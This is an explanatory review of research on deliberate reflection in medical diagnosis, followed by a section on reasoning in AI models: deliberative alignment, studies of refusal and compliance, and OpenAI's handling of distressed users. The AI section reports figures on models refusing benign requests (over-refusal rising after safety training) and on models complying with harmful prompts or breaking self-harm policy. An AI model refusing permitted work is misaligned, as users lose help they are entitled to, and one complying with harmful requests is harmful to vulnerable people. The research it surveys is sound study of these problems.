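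The list helped only when it included the correct disease. When it didn't, students were no more accurate than the group that gave only a final diagnosis, although they spent over a minute longer on each case and were about ten points more confident. A list that omits the correct disease could therefore discourage a physician from looking further.

On these figures, students with a list would still do better than students without one if the list included the right disease in more than about one case in five. A good list of causes of breathlessness should easily meet that threshold, but a list for a vaguer complaint such as tiredness might have to be very long to do so.

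Asking students to write down alternative diagnoses made little difference to their accuracy, which rose by an estimated 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval -5 to 14). It also didn't lead them to order more tests or more relevant ones, which is evidence against the hope that reflection would improve how people search for information in a clinic. But these students wrote down alternatives while they were still investigating, and nobody told them to test a first diagnosis against the findings.

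Deliberate reflection doesn't fit neatly into either of AHRQ's categories. The instructions name no diseases, so physicians have to supply the medical content themselves. But unlike a typical process checklist, they direct attention to the patient's findings rather than to possible biases. Mamede and Schmidt think this focus on findings is why their procedure works and bias checklists don't.

### Why reflection might work

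Mamede and Schmidt tentatively suggest several reasons why deliberate reflection helps, one of which is that it brings more knowledge to mind. In an experiment they describe, students diagnosed cases and then wrote down what they knew about diseases that cause jaundice. Those who had used deliberate reflection recalled more accurate information than those who had listed possible diagnoses. This would explain why physicians need relevant knowledge to benefit, and why a list of diseases can help someone who fails to recall the right one.

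Recalling the right disease is not enough for a correct diagnosis, since students in both the 2018 trial and the Berlin experiment often wrote it down and then chose another.

Rereading the findings with a new disease in mind might help physicians make that choice. This would explain why checking helped physicians only when they re-examined the simulator. It could also explain the small gains in Bern, where nobody had to consider a new disease. The directed-search trial is harder to explain this way, because participants compared the findings with three diseases and still did no better than people who gave a first impression.

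The remaining explanation, from Mamede and colleagues' 2012 analysis, is that reflection moves attention from striking findings to relevant ones. Residents in the experiment made fewer errors triggered by distracting features when they reflected, but the 50 students showed no such change (P = 0.97 for all types of diagnosis together). Mamede and colleagues suggest that the students knew too little to recognise which of the less striking findings mattered.

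A shift of attention could explain why an ECG checklist helps, since it shows physicians where to look. It could also explain why a plain second look sometimes helps, since a physician who has already noticed the striking detail may read the rest more carefully. But students who listed all the features of an ECG before diagnosing it must have looked beyond the striking ones, and they did not benefit. In Bern, the instruction to look for contradicting findings should have shifted attention the most, yet physicians who received it benefited no more than average.

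## Whether physicians know when to reflect and can learn the habit

Outside an experiment, physicians would have to choose for themselves which cases to reflect on. That would be easy if they always felt doubtful when their diagnosis was wrong. If they don't, medical schools might still be able to teach reflection as a habit, so that physicians do it without first deciding that a case needs it.

### When a case seems difficult

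Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Influence of perceived difficulty of cases on physicians' diagnostic reasoning*, ran two experiments in Brazilian teaching hospitals on what makes doctors start reflecting. In the first, 20 residents diagnosed ten cases, presented either neutrally or with a warning that other physicians had failed to diagnose them. Residents were significantly more accurate when warned, and rated the same cases as more complex and less common. In the second, 18 residents thought aloud while diagnosing two cases. After the warning, they spent longer, remembered more of the findings and drew more inferences from them.

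The higher accuracy and the longer times therefore come from different experiments. Researchers at McMaster University later wrote that the team could not reproduce the gain in accuracy with new cases. If the gain is real, it may be further evidence that physicians have knowledge they don't use.

But the warning also gave residents a clue that the first disease to come to mind was probably wrong, since other physicians had failed to diagnose the case and had probably thought of that disease too. Residents may have done better because they discounted the obvious answer, without reflecting much more than usual. This would explain why the warning helped when general advice to be careful did not. It also limits the use of the finding, because physicians seldom get such a clue, except perhaps when a patient comes back unwell after another doctor's treatment.

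### Letting residents choose what to revise

In 2015, the McMaster researchers tested what happens when residents have to rely on their own judgement. They asked 47 residents to diagnose 16 cases quickly, in about 20 minutes total. The residents then went through all the cases again, with no procedure to follow, and could keep or change each diagnosis. Half could reread the full case, while the others saw only the patient's main complaint and photograph.

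The residents changed 60 of their 745 diagnoses, or 8%. Their average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2 (P = 0.03). The average for the changed diagnoses rose much more, from 0.64 to 0.90, but a gain of 0.26 on 8% of the cases adds only about 0.02 to the overall average.

The table shows which diagnoses they changed. (The published breakdown adds up to 62 changes instead of 60.)

| First diagnosis | Number | Changed |
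|---|---|---|
| Completely wrong | 158 | 28 (18%) |
| Partly right | 279 | 28 (10%) |
| Right | About 309 | 6 (2%) |

Residents had some sense of when they were wrong, since they were about nine times as likely to change a completely wrong diagnosis as a right one. But they kept 130 of the 158 completely wrong diagnoses. Third-year residents changed 5% of their diagnoses and first-years changed 10%, although the third-years were not significantly more accurate.

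Accuracy rose by only one percentage point here, compared with 7 to 15 points in Mamede and Schmidt's experiments, where researchers imposed reflection on residents. But the experiments differed in more than the freedom to choose. The McMaster residents spent an average of 97 seconds on a case the first time and 17 seconds the second, hardly enough to reread it. The physicians in Bern who had to look again without further instructions took 79 seconds and also gained only about two points. A better test of self-selection would give all residents the same reflection procedure, let half of them choose their cases and assign cases at random to the other half.

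Imposed reflection can also lead people to change correct diagnoses. The students in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* changed 17% of their diagnoses, twice the McMaster rate, and more of those changes were harmful than helpful. The McMaster residents ended with 13 more correct diagnoses than they started with. Their greater medical knowledge may fully explain the difference, but people who change only the diagnoses they doubt should also make fewer harmful changes.

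The McMaster researchers concluded that residents who knew enough got the case right the first time, and that the others knew too little to benefit from reflecting. Their results fit equally well with the possibility that some residents knew enough to correct an error but felt no doubt, so they didn't examine the case closely enough to use what they knew.

There is very little evidence from hospitals. Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Reboot*, asked senior residents to use a tool for rethinking the diagnosis if it was still uncertain 24 hours after admission. Residents identified 32 such patients in six months, only seven of them while the tool was in use. They ruled out the leading diagnosis in three of those seven, and in 13 of the other 25. These numbers are too small to judge the tool. Because the tool is used only when the diagnosis is uncertain, it also excludes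 patients whose doctors are confident but wrong, who may need it most.

### Confidence as a guide

Physicians can choose well which cases to reflect on only if they tend to be more confident when they are right. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* explains that psychologists have two ways of measuring this, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely a physician's overall confidence matches their accuracy, so a well-calibrated physician who expects to be wrong 10% of the time is wrong about that often. A physician with good resolution is more confident in right diagnoses than in wrong ones.

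Suppose two physicians each diagnose 60 of 100 cases correctly. The first is 60% confident every time, which is perfect calibration but doesn't help in choosing which cases to reflect on. The second is overconfident, at 90% when right and 80% when wrong, but has perfect resolution, because reviewing every diagnosis with less than 85% confidence would catch all 40 errors and nothing else. But this physician doesn't know that 85% is the right threshold, and would never reflect if they decided to do so only when less than 75% sure.

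*Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* links overconfidence to premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early) and to fewer requests for tests. Dermatologists change their minds less often about whether a skin lesion is malignant when they feel more confident, according to *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge*.

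Costa Filho and colleagues hoped that reflection would reduce overconfidence, because students who look for evidence against a diagnosis ought to become less sure of it. Their 61 students gave a confidence rating from 1 to 10 for each of the 12 skin images. The table shows the results after students had either reflected or done a crossword, with the ratings converted to percentages:

| | Correct, crossword | Confidence, crossword | Correct, reflection | Confidence, reflection |
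|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six easier images | 60% | 66% | 77% | 69% |
| Six harder images | 17% | 52% | 23% | 59% |
| All images | 38% | 59% | 50% | 64% |

The students who reflected were significantly more accurate than those who did the crossword, by 11 points (P = 0.002). But about half of that gap existed before they reflected, so the change in each group is a better measure. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points with reflection and fell by 2.1 with the crossword (P = 0.02). Neither confidence nor calibration differed significantly between the groups. Students were overconfident by an average of 15 points after reflecting and 20 points after the crossword (P = 0.20).

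Students were far more overconfident on the harder images. Across both groups, accuracy was 49 points lower on those images than on the easier ones, but confidence was only 12 points lower. Students who reflected on a hard image for three and a half minutes were just as overconfident as those who did a crossword.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers sorted the images by how well these same students did on them, so any image that misled most of them ended up in the harder half. A rating of 6 out of 10 also doesn't necessarily mean that a student expects to be right 60% of the time. Even so, students who reflected only when they felt unsure would have missed many of their errors. They might also have missed much of the benefit, because the reflection group's lead was larger on the easier images (17 points versus 6), though some of that lead probably existed from the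 start.

Costa Filho and colleagues suggest that people judge their performance mainly by how good they think they are at a type of task, and less by how the particular case is going. The students' estimates of how many images they had got right did not correlate significantly with their actual scores. The researchers also point out that recognising a wrong answer takes much the same knowledge as giving the right one, so people are most overconfident about the subjects they know least well.

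If Mamede and Schmidt are right, reflection can't help with cases that are beyond a physician's knowledge, so physicians lose nothing by failing to reflect on them, though they should still ask a colleague. Physicians do need to recognize when to reflect on cases where they know the disease but have missed it. Nobody has measured calibration on those cases separately.

Residents also seem to have some resolution, since those in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* were about 12 percentage points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. But they would have liked to consult another source almost as often when they were right (59% of cases) as when they were wrong (68%), and the difference could be due to chance.

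Low confidence may be a sign of errors that speed does not reveal. The 28 residents who gave the misleading diagnosis as quickly as a correct one were less confident in it (54% against 63%). But the difference did not meet the researchers' stricter threshold for significance, so it needs to be tested again.

### Teaching the procedure

If physicians can't reliably tell when to reflect, they might learn to do it by habit. *Can We Teach Reflective Reasoning in General-Practice Training Through Example-Based Learning* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 44 first-year residents in the Netherlands. One group practised the procedure on six cases, another studied tables that experts had filled in for the same cases, and a control group only diagnosed the cases. All the residents then diagnosed 12 new cases the same day and another 12 a week later, without being told to reflect.

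The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in the time they took. After the second test, the residents explained their reasoning in writing, and the researchers counted how often they mentioned evidence against a diagnosis, missing findings or alternatives. These made up 11% to 14% of the points residents made in each of the three groups. The study had fewer than the 81 residents the researchers wanted, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

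They offer three explanations. One session may not have been enough, or the residents may already have had a fixed way of diagnosing that they saw no reason to change. It may also be impossible to teach reflection as a general skill, because physicians decide whether to reflect largely unconsciously, based on how difficult a case seems.

In their 2022 study, Kuhn and colleagues tried a more demanding lesson, in which residents studied three completed examples and then recorded two videos explaining the procedure to an imaginary fellow resident. The residents learned the procedure. Of the 17 whose first video the researchers could use, 11 explained the steps perfectly and the other six were unclear on one point.

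One to three weeks later, the 28 residents who had taken this lesson and a control group of 28 others thought aloud while diagnosing four new cases. Evidence against a diagnosis, missing findings and alternatives made up 31% of the points raised by the trained group and 29% of those raised by the control group. The trained group scored 0.59 for accuracy and the control group 0.51, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.26). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.06 to 0.22, so the trial doesn't rule out a benefit as large as the one from imposed reflection. Thinking aloud may have made the control group reflect more than usual, and some of the residents' teachers said they always expect trainees to consider several diagnoses.

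Researchers at the Erasmus Medical Centre had more success when they gave the same kind of lesson to medical students. About a week after the lesson, 119 students diagnosed six cases, each of which fitted two diseases equally well, and wrote down what they remembered of each case. The trained students recalled 60% of the features that pointed to the disease they had not chosen, compared with 53% in the control group (P = 0.01), which suggests that they had paid more attention to the alternative. They took no longer over the cases than the control group did.

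Before the last three cases, the researchers told the students that these would be difficult. The control group then recalled about as many of the distinguishing features overall as the trained group. The researchers conclude that untrained students could also reflect but needed a prompt. This interpretation is reasonable, but the cases described as difficult always came last, when students already knew they would have to recall the details, and the control group may have read more carefully for that reason.

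The students may have learned the habit because their way of diagnosing was less settled than the residents'. The researchers also measured the habit differently, by recall instead of by the reasons participants gave, which could also explain the result. This trial couldn't measure whether the habit makes diagnoses more accurate, because no case had a single right answer.

### Reflection as practice for later cases

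A physician can reflect to get the present case right or to learn something for the next one. The two aims can conflict in the short term. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2012), in *Reflection as a strategy to foster medical students' acquisition of diagnostic competence*, had 46 fourth-year students practise on six cases in one of three ways. The students then diagnosed new cases of the same diseases, once straight after practice and once a week later. The table shows their average scores, from 0 to 1:

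| How students practised | Immediate test | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Gave one diagnosis at once | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Listed several possible diagnoses | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Reflected | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Reflection did not improve the students' diagnoses during practice, and they did worse than the other two groups on a test immediately afterwards. A week later they did significantly better than both. Reflecting on six cases may have tired them, which would explain their low scores on the first test but not why they overtook the others. They may also have noticed what they didn't know and looked it up during the week.

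Such a reversal could be partly due to chance, since each group had only about 15 students, but the later benefit appeared again in a larger experiment. In *How can students' diagnostic competence benefit most from practice with clinical cases?*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2014) taught 110 fourth-year students in the same three ways. A week later, students who had reflected scored 0.67 on new cases of the practised diseases, compared with 0.51 for those who had listed several diagnoses and 0.36 for those who had given only one. The students who had reflected also scored higher on diseases they had not practised but that were plausible alternatives to the practised ones (0.44, against 0.33 and 0.32).

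These gains are larger than most gains from reflecting on the current case, probably because students who compare similar diseases learn to tell them apart. Kuhn and colleagues found no such benefit in 2020, even though most of their new cases shared a main complaint with the practice cases. Their residents probably already knew the diseases better than the students did and had less to gain.

Students also seem to learn more when someone tells them which diseases to compare. For *Fostering novice students' diagnostic ability*, Mamede, Figueiredo-Soares and colleagues (2019) asked 80 third-year students to practise reflection. Some had to think of the alternative diagnoses themselves, while others received a list. Two weeks later, those who had thought of their own alternatives scored 0.41 on the practised diseases, and those given the list scored 0.58. All the students did very badly on related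 diseases that they hadn't practised. Beginners may know too few diseases to choose useful comparisons on their own.

### Practice against availability bias

Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, used practice of this kind to protect physicians from availability bias. They recruited 91 second-year residents from eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. In a two-hour exercise, each resident reflected on cases of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice, listed the findings that distinguished the possible diseases, and compared the list with tables that experts had completed.

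A week later, the researchers showed each resident a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. The residents then diagnosed six cases with other causes, three that resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three that resembled viral hepatitis. Residents who had practised on the same group of diseases as the misleading first case (the "immunised" residents) scored 0.40 on the cases that resembled it, and the other residents scored 0.24 (P = 0.004).

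On the remaining cases, it was the other residents who had practised the relevant diseases. The results are therefore easier to understand if we sort them by practice:

| | Had practised these diseases | Had practised the other group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing a similar disease | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Without seeing one | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The misleading case seems to have lowered residents' scores by 0.12 when they had not practised the diseases and by only 0.01 when they had. The evidence that practice protected them against bias is weaker than the P value above suggests. The difference between these two drops is 0.11, which is also the difference between the immunised residents' total scores and the others': (0.40 + 0.36) − (0.24 + 0.41) = 0.11. The researchers tested that overall comparison and found no significant difference (P = 0.17). The experiment is therefore better evidence that practice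 helps with the practised diseases than that it blocks availability bias.

The experiment also gives little support to the idea that residents can learn a general habit of reflection. Every resident had spent two hours reflecting, yet those who had practised on the other group of diseases did poorly after seeing a misleading case. Mamede and colleagues attribute the better results of the rest to their knowledge of the particular diseases, which is close to the position of Norman and his colleagues at McMaster. It is unclear how much of that knowledge came from reflecting, because the residents also studied the experts' answers.

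A hospital would need separate exercises on chest pain or breathlessness to prepare residents for those complaints. Mamede and colleagues also expect that residents would have to repeat each exercise for the effect to last.

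## What AI models gain from reasoning over written policy

Medical schools have struggled to make reflection a habit, but a developer can train a language model to reason before every answer. A reasoning model works through the request in a passage of text, called a chain of thought, before it replies. Some developers also train their models to apply a written policy, or specification, in the chain of thought. OpenAI has used this method since 2024, and for a few weeks in 2025 it routed distressed users to a reasoning model partly because the model was trained this way. Experiments since then have had mixed results on how much such reasoning improves a model's decisions, and few involve conversations with people in distress.

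### How deliberative alignment works

According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), earlier models helped with some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones (over-refusal) partly because they had to answer immediately. They had also never seen the policy itself. In older methods, people or other models used the policy to judge sample answers, and the model had to infer the rules from those judgements. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text, in five steps:

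1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It takes prompts from several safety categories, adds the policy text for the category to each prompt, and has the model reason about the request and answer it.
3. A scoring model that can also see the policy rates the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model to reproduce the remaining examples, including the reasoning that refers to the policy. This is supervised fine-tuning. The policy is no longer in the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall it.
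5. The model then practises on prompts by reinforcement learning. The scoring model rewards answers that follow the policy, which makes similar answers more likely in future.

Nobody has to write the example reasoning or answers by hand. Suppose a user who has mentioned a recent bereavement asks how many sleeping tablets are too many. The trained model might recall the policy on self-harm, note that the question could be about safe use or about suicide, and decide to ask whether the user is safe before discussing doses.

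In December 2024, OpenAI compared o1, a model trained this way, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On two public tests, o1 was better both at refusing malicious requests and at answering harmless ones. Both results matter because any model can refuse more malicious requests by refusing more requests overall. But o1 differed from the other models in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning over policy.

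OpenAI did not release its policies or training examples. *STAR-1* (2025) provided an open version, which combined the published policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic into rules for eight categories of request and used only 1,000 examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes several similar methods. It also cites a finding that training on simple reasoning can make models about as safe as training on more elaborate reasoning.

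A model can also learn to reason about safety and still give an unsafe answer. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models as teachers to write example reasoning for six student models. The students learned to reason about policy but kept some of the unsafe behaviour they had before training. When the researchers sampled eight replies to each harmful request, more than half were safe for many of the requests that had received an unsafe reply on a single try.

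Unsafe replies also left the student's internal state closer to that of the same model before training. Pathmanathan and Huang used this difference to choose the safest-looking of the eight replies, which reduced the rate of unsafe replies by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests. Accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge fell by 8% and 11%.

This was a harder test of the method than OpenAI's own use of it, because the student models had to imitate a different model's reasoning, while OpenAI's model learned from its own. A larger teacher did not always produce a safer student. The students may therefore fail more often than OpenAI's models.

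### Does the reasoning change the decision?

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four reasoning models that anyone can download: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The main test set had 2,500 harmful prompts, which a model should refuse, and 2,885 benign ones, which it should answer. Four other AI models classified each final reply as a refusal or not.

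The researchers first tested how early they could predict whether the model's final reply would be a refusal. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers took these numbers from the start of the chain of thought, before any visible reasoning, and fitted a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict the outcome from them.

The probe predicted whether the model would refuse a prompt with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt that the model went on to refuse than to a randomly chosen one that it went on to answer. Guessing would produce 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. A probe that used only the first word of the reasoning did little better than guessing, so the useful information was in the model's internal state.

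This result alone doesn't make the reasoning useless. A teacher can often predict whether a pupil will solve a sum, but the pupil still has to work it out. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts are clear enough for a model to decide correctly without deliberating.

In other, more direct tests, they cut off the chains of thought at various points and sampled eight final replies from each point. Even with only the first fifth of the reasoning, the eight replies usually agreed. On their measure of disagreement, unanimous replies score 0 and replies chosen by coin flip would average 0.875. All four models scored below 0.2. A score of 0.2 is roughly what we would see if one reply differed from the other seven in just under half of the cases and all eight agreed in the rest.

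The researchers also switched reasoning on and off. They sampled 32 replies to each prompt in each mode and recorded the majority outcome. This outcome was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt type. With reasoning on, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more often with both harmful and benign requests, while GPT-OSS refused more of both.

Reasoning changed up to 30% of outcomes, so it clearly affects some decisions. But no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones.

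Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought looked like real deliberation, with at least one reversal from an argument for refusing to an argument for helping. To test whether a reversal affected the refusal rate, Ri and colleagues sampled 100 replies from the point just before it and 100 from just after. In 71% to 92% of reversals, the rate did not change significantly. When it did change, it nearly always moved in the direction the new argument supported, so the models do sometimes deliberate.

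Ri and colleagues also trained the four models on the STAR-1 examples, which makes their study a partial test of deliberative alignment. The table shows how often each model made the two kinds of error:

| Model | Complied with harmful prompts: before | After STAR-1 | Refused benign prompts: before | After STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 41.0% | 6.0% | 45.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 39.2% | 21.2% | 49.8% |
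| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 35.8% | 38.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 71.7% | 44.9% | 14.8% |

After the training, three models refused more prompts of both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B complied with more of both. The sum of the two error rates roughly measures how well a model tells the two kinds apart. A model that refused every prompt would score 0 + 100 = 100, and so would one that never refused. Training lowered the total by 3 to 6 points for the three models that refused more (for Qwen, from 92.9 to 86.5) and raised it by 15 for GPT-OSS-20B. Seven of the eight totals are above 80, partly because the researchers chose difficult harmful prompts.

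STAR-1 uses only the supervised step, with 1,000 examples, so these results don't show that OpenAI's full method fails. The models were also of moderate size, and size may matter. In *SafeRBench* (2025), switching reasoning on made mid-sized Qwen models safer but the smallest and largest ones riskier. It is therefore unclear whether Ri and colleagues' results hold for the much larger models most people use.

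Their study also classified every reply as either a refusal or an answer. This misses most of what matters to a distressed person, who often asks for nothing that a model should refuse. Two replies can count as answers even if only one addresses the possibility that the person is in danger. The prompts were also single requests, whereas distress may only become clear over several messages.

Ri and colleagues did not report separate results for clear and ambiguous prompts, so their averages could hide a benefit of reasoning in ambiguous cases too. They cite other studies in which researchers could read a model's final answer from its early internal state much better when the question was easy than when it was hard.

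### Reasoning with the policy in view

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, first published in September 2025. They wrote 103 rules, about half on safety and the rest on helpfulness, for five uses of a model, including health education, children's stories and travel planning. Each use had 300 prompts, 200 of them unsafe. The models had the rules in the prompt, whereas a model trained with deliberative alignment has to recall its policy.

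GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply followed each rule. A reply that broke any safety rule scored 0. A safe reply scored 0.3 plus 0.7 times the share of relevant helpfulness rules it followed, so one that followed six out of ten scored 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. A model that refused everything and followed no helpfulness rules would score only 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues tested 33 models and several ways of making them reason longer or revise their answers. These methods generally helped. The researchers' own method has the model reason first about being helpful, then about staying within the safety rules, and finally about whether it has followed all the rules. It raised Qwen3-14B's score from 51.03% to 62.92%. GPT-4.1 scored 69.20% and GPT-5-chat 82.14%. The researchers attribute GPT-5-chat's ability to be both safe and helpful largely to OpenAI's training in "safe completions", which teaches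 a model to give as much help as it safely can.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ri and colleagues tested whether reasoning improves a model's choice between refusing and answering, while Zhang and colleagues also gave credit for following detailed instructions. A model given about 20 rules can check a draft against each one, and could raise its score a lot this way without getting better at judging which requests are harmful.

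The content of the extra reasoning may also matter. Ri and colleagues tested three methods that insert general safety reminders or self-checks into the chain of thought. In Olmo, these reduced compliance with harmful prompts from 71% to 31–38%, but raised refusals of benign prompts from 21% to 44–49%. Zhang and colleagues' method has the model consider helpfulness as well as safety, which may help it avoid refusing too much.

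### OpenAI's decision to route distressed users

In August 2025, ChatGPT began using a router, which chooses between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model for each message. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed people in sensitive situations and listed long conversations among the areas to improve. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had picked.

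OpenAI gave two reasons for the decision. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests, models trained with deliberative alignment followed safety guidelines more consistently. Both are reasons to expect better replies to people in distress, but the announcement included no measurements of such replies.

The arrangement lasted only until 3 October, when OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, and began sending these conversations to it instead. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that Instant now performed "just as well" as Thinking in such conversations and could help people sooner.

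OpenAI later published scores that allow a rough check of this claim. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the scores for the August version of Instant, and OpenAI's November report on GPT-5.1 gives the others. Each score is the share of difficult conversations in which the model's reply did not break OpenAI's policy. "Mental health" means possible delusions, psychosis or mania.

| Model | Mental health | Intent to self-harm |
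|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 0.273 | 0.874 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.466 | 0.959 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 0.944 | 0.893 |

In the mental health conversations, GPT-5 Thinking broke policy less often than the August version of Instant, but still more than half the time. The updated Instant broke it in about 6% of them. Reasoning may account for some of the 19-point gap between Thinking and the older Instant, but retraining Instant cut its violation rate by 67 percentage points.

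In conversations about intent to self-harm, the reasoning model broke policy 4% of the time, compared with 11% for the updated Instant. This casts doubt on OpenAI's claim that Instant did just as well in the conversations where an error could be most dangerous. But the same Instant model scored 0.933 in October, so the results vary between rounds of testing. The models were also trained differently, so none of these gaps measures the effect of reasoning alone.

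More than 170 mental health experts helped with the October update by writing ideal answers, rating replies and advising on policy, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of judgements, so a score of 0.94 from an automated grader doesn't mean that clinicians would approve of 94% of the replies.

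### How ChatGPT handles distress in late 2026

OpenAI has since blurred the line between fast and reasoning models. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes a fast model that decides when to reason before answering. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the mental health and emotional reliance tests, although early data from real conversations suggested a slight improvement on mental health.

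*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI also began to use reasoning in the background. A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes short "safety summaries" of worrying things a user said in earlier conversations, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious risk. With these and related changes, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm tests that spanned several conversations. Because the summaries gave the chat model new information, the gain doesn't show how much the model would improve by reasoning longer about the same message.

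By August 2026, OpenAI was running its safety tests, including those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that this setting covers the vast majority of usage. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with policy, down from 96.7% for the previous default model. OpenAI did not see a similar decline in trials with real users.

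OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that GPT-6 came to ChatGPT in October 2026, with settings from Instant to Extra High reasoning. The last routing change described in the model release notes, which run to May 2026, sent distressed users to the fast model. Most people who confide in ChatGPT therefore probably still get a reply written with little explicit reasoning.

### Reasoning on and off in crisis conversations

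The closest thing to a direct test is *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models talked with simulated patients in 200 scenarios, for up to 20 turns each. In 160 scenarios the patient was at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes several at once, and the risk could emerge gradually. GPT-4o scored the conversations, and it matched clinicians' consensus on 94% of the items in a check.

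The researchers had 30 pairs of results, each from one model and one prompt, with more reasoning in one result and little or none in the other. More reasoning improved the handling of risk in 9 pairs and worsened it in 21, with an average change of −0.58 points on a 100-point scale. The 95% confidence intervals ran from about −1.6 to +0.4 with an ordinary prompt and from −1.3 to +0.4 with a therapeutic one. These intervals rule out a large average benefit but not a small one.

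If the pairs were independent, a split as uneven as 9 to 21 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But the 30 pairs come from 15 models, so the 4% figure overstates the evidence that reasoning does harm. The effect also varied between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 4.59 points and Claude Fable 5 gained 2.93, while Grok 4.3 lost 4.60.

A ceiling effect doesn't fully explain the lack of benefit. Models scored 99.8 on average for clinical judgement, which left almost no room for improvement, but only 79.9 for exploring risk by asking the right questions. Vowels and colleagues conclude that more deliberation did not reliably strengthen the behaviours that keep people safe.

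Reasoning has had mixed results on related tasks. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), models estimated the severity of post-traumatic stress from text, and their average error fell from 9.56 to 8.23 points on the symptom scale at a high reasoning setting. But a model that assesses distress more accurately may not reply to it any better. In *JaleesBench* (2026), which tests the quality of personal counsel, switching reasoning on hardly changed the scores of three models. The researchers thought the models failed to recognise what kind of situation they were in, and that more reasoning could not make up for this.

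### Clear and ambiguous cases

The K-Bench averages combine clear and ambiguous conversations, so they can't show whether reasoning helps mainly with the ambiguous ones. No published experiment appears to have tested this in crisis conversations. Results from other tasks offer some support for a pattern like the one Mamede and colleagues reported in 2008, in which reflection helped physicians with complex cases but not simple ones.

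*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested models as judges of other models' replies, both with and without reasoning. For routine chat, both modes were right 93% of the time. In a harder set of chats, reasoning produced the right judgement in 23% of cases where the quick judgement was wrong. Reasoning brought moderate gains on safety questions.

The evidence on emotion is more directly relevant. In *PerSo* (2026), models inferred what people in persuasive conversations felt, believed and intended. Reasoning raised the largest Qwen model's accuracy on emotions from 41% to 49%, but lowered a mid-sized one's accuracy on intentions from 74% to 67%. The researchers suggest that emotions are often implicit, while other things are more openly stated. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), reasoning similarly helped models slightly with recognising fine shades of emotion but made them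 worse at telling positive reviews from negative ones.

In both studies, however, the emotion task was also the one models did worst on without reasoning. Reasoning may help with ambiguity, or it may just help where there are more errors to correct.

A conversation can also be ambiguous because the danger becomes clear only from scattered remarks. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on requests whose harmful purpose emerged only from details spread through a long text. More reasoning made the model safer, particularly when the details were harder to put together. With little reasoning, it often pieced the request together correctly but failed to recognise it as harmful. The paper tested harmful requests rather than signs of distress, but both require a model to connect scattered details.

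More reasoning doesn't always help on harder tasks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can work out what people know and believe about one another. More reasoning made no significant difference on the less complex tests and lowered performance on the most complex one.

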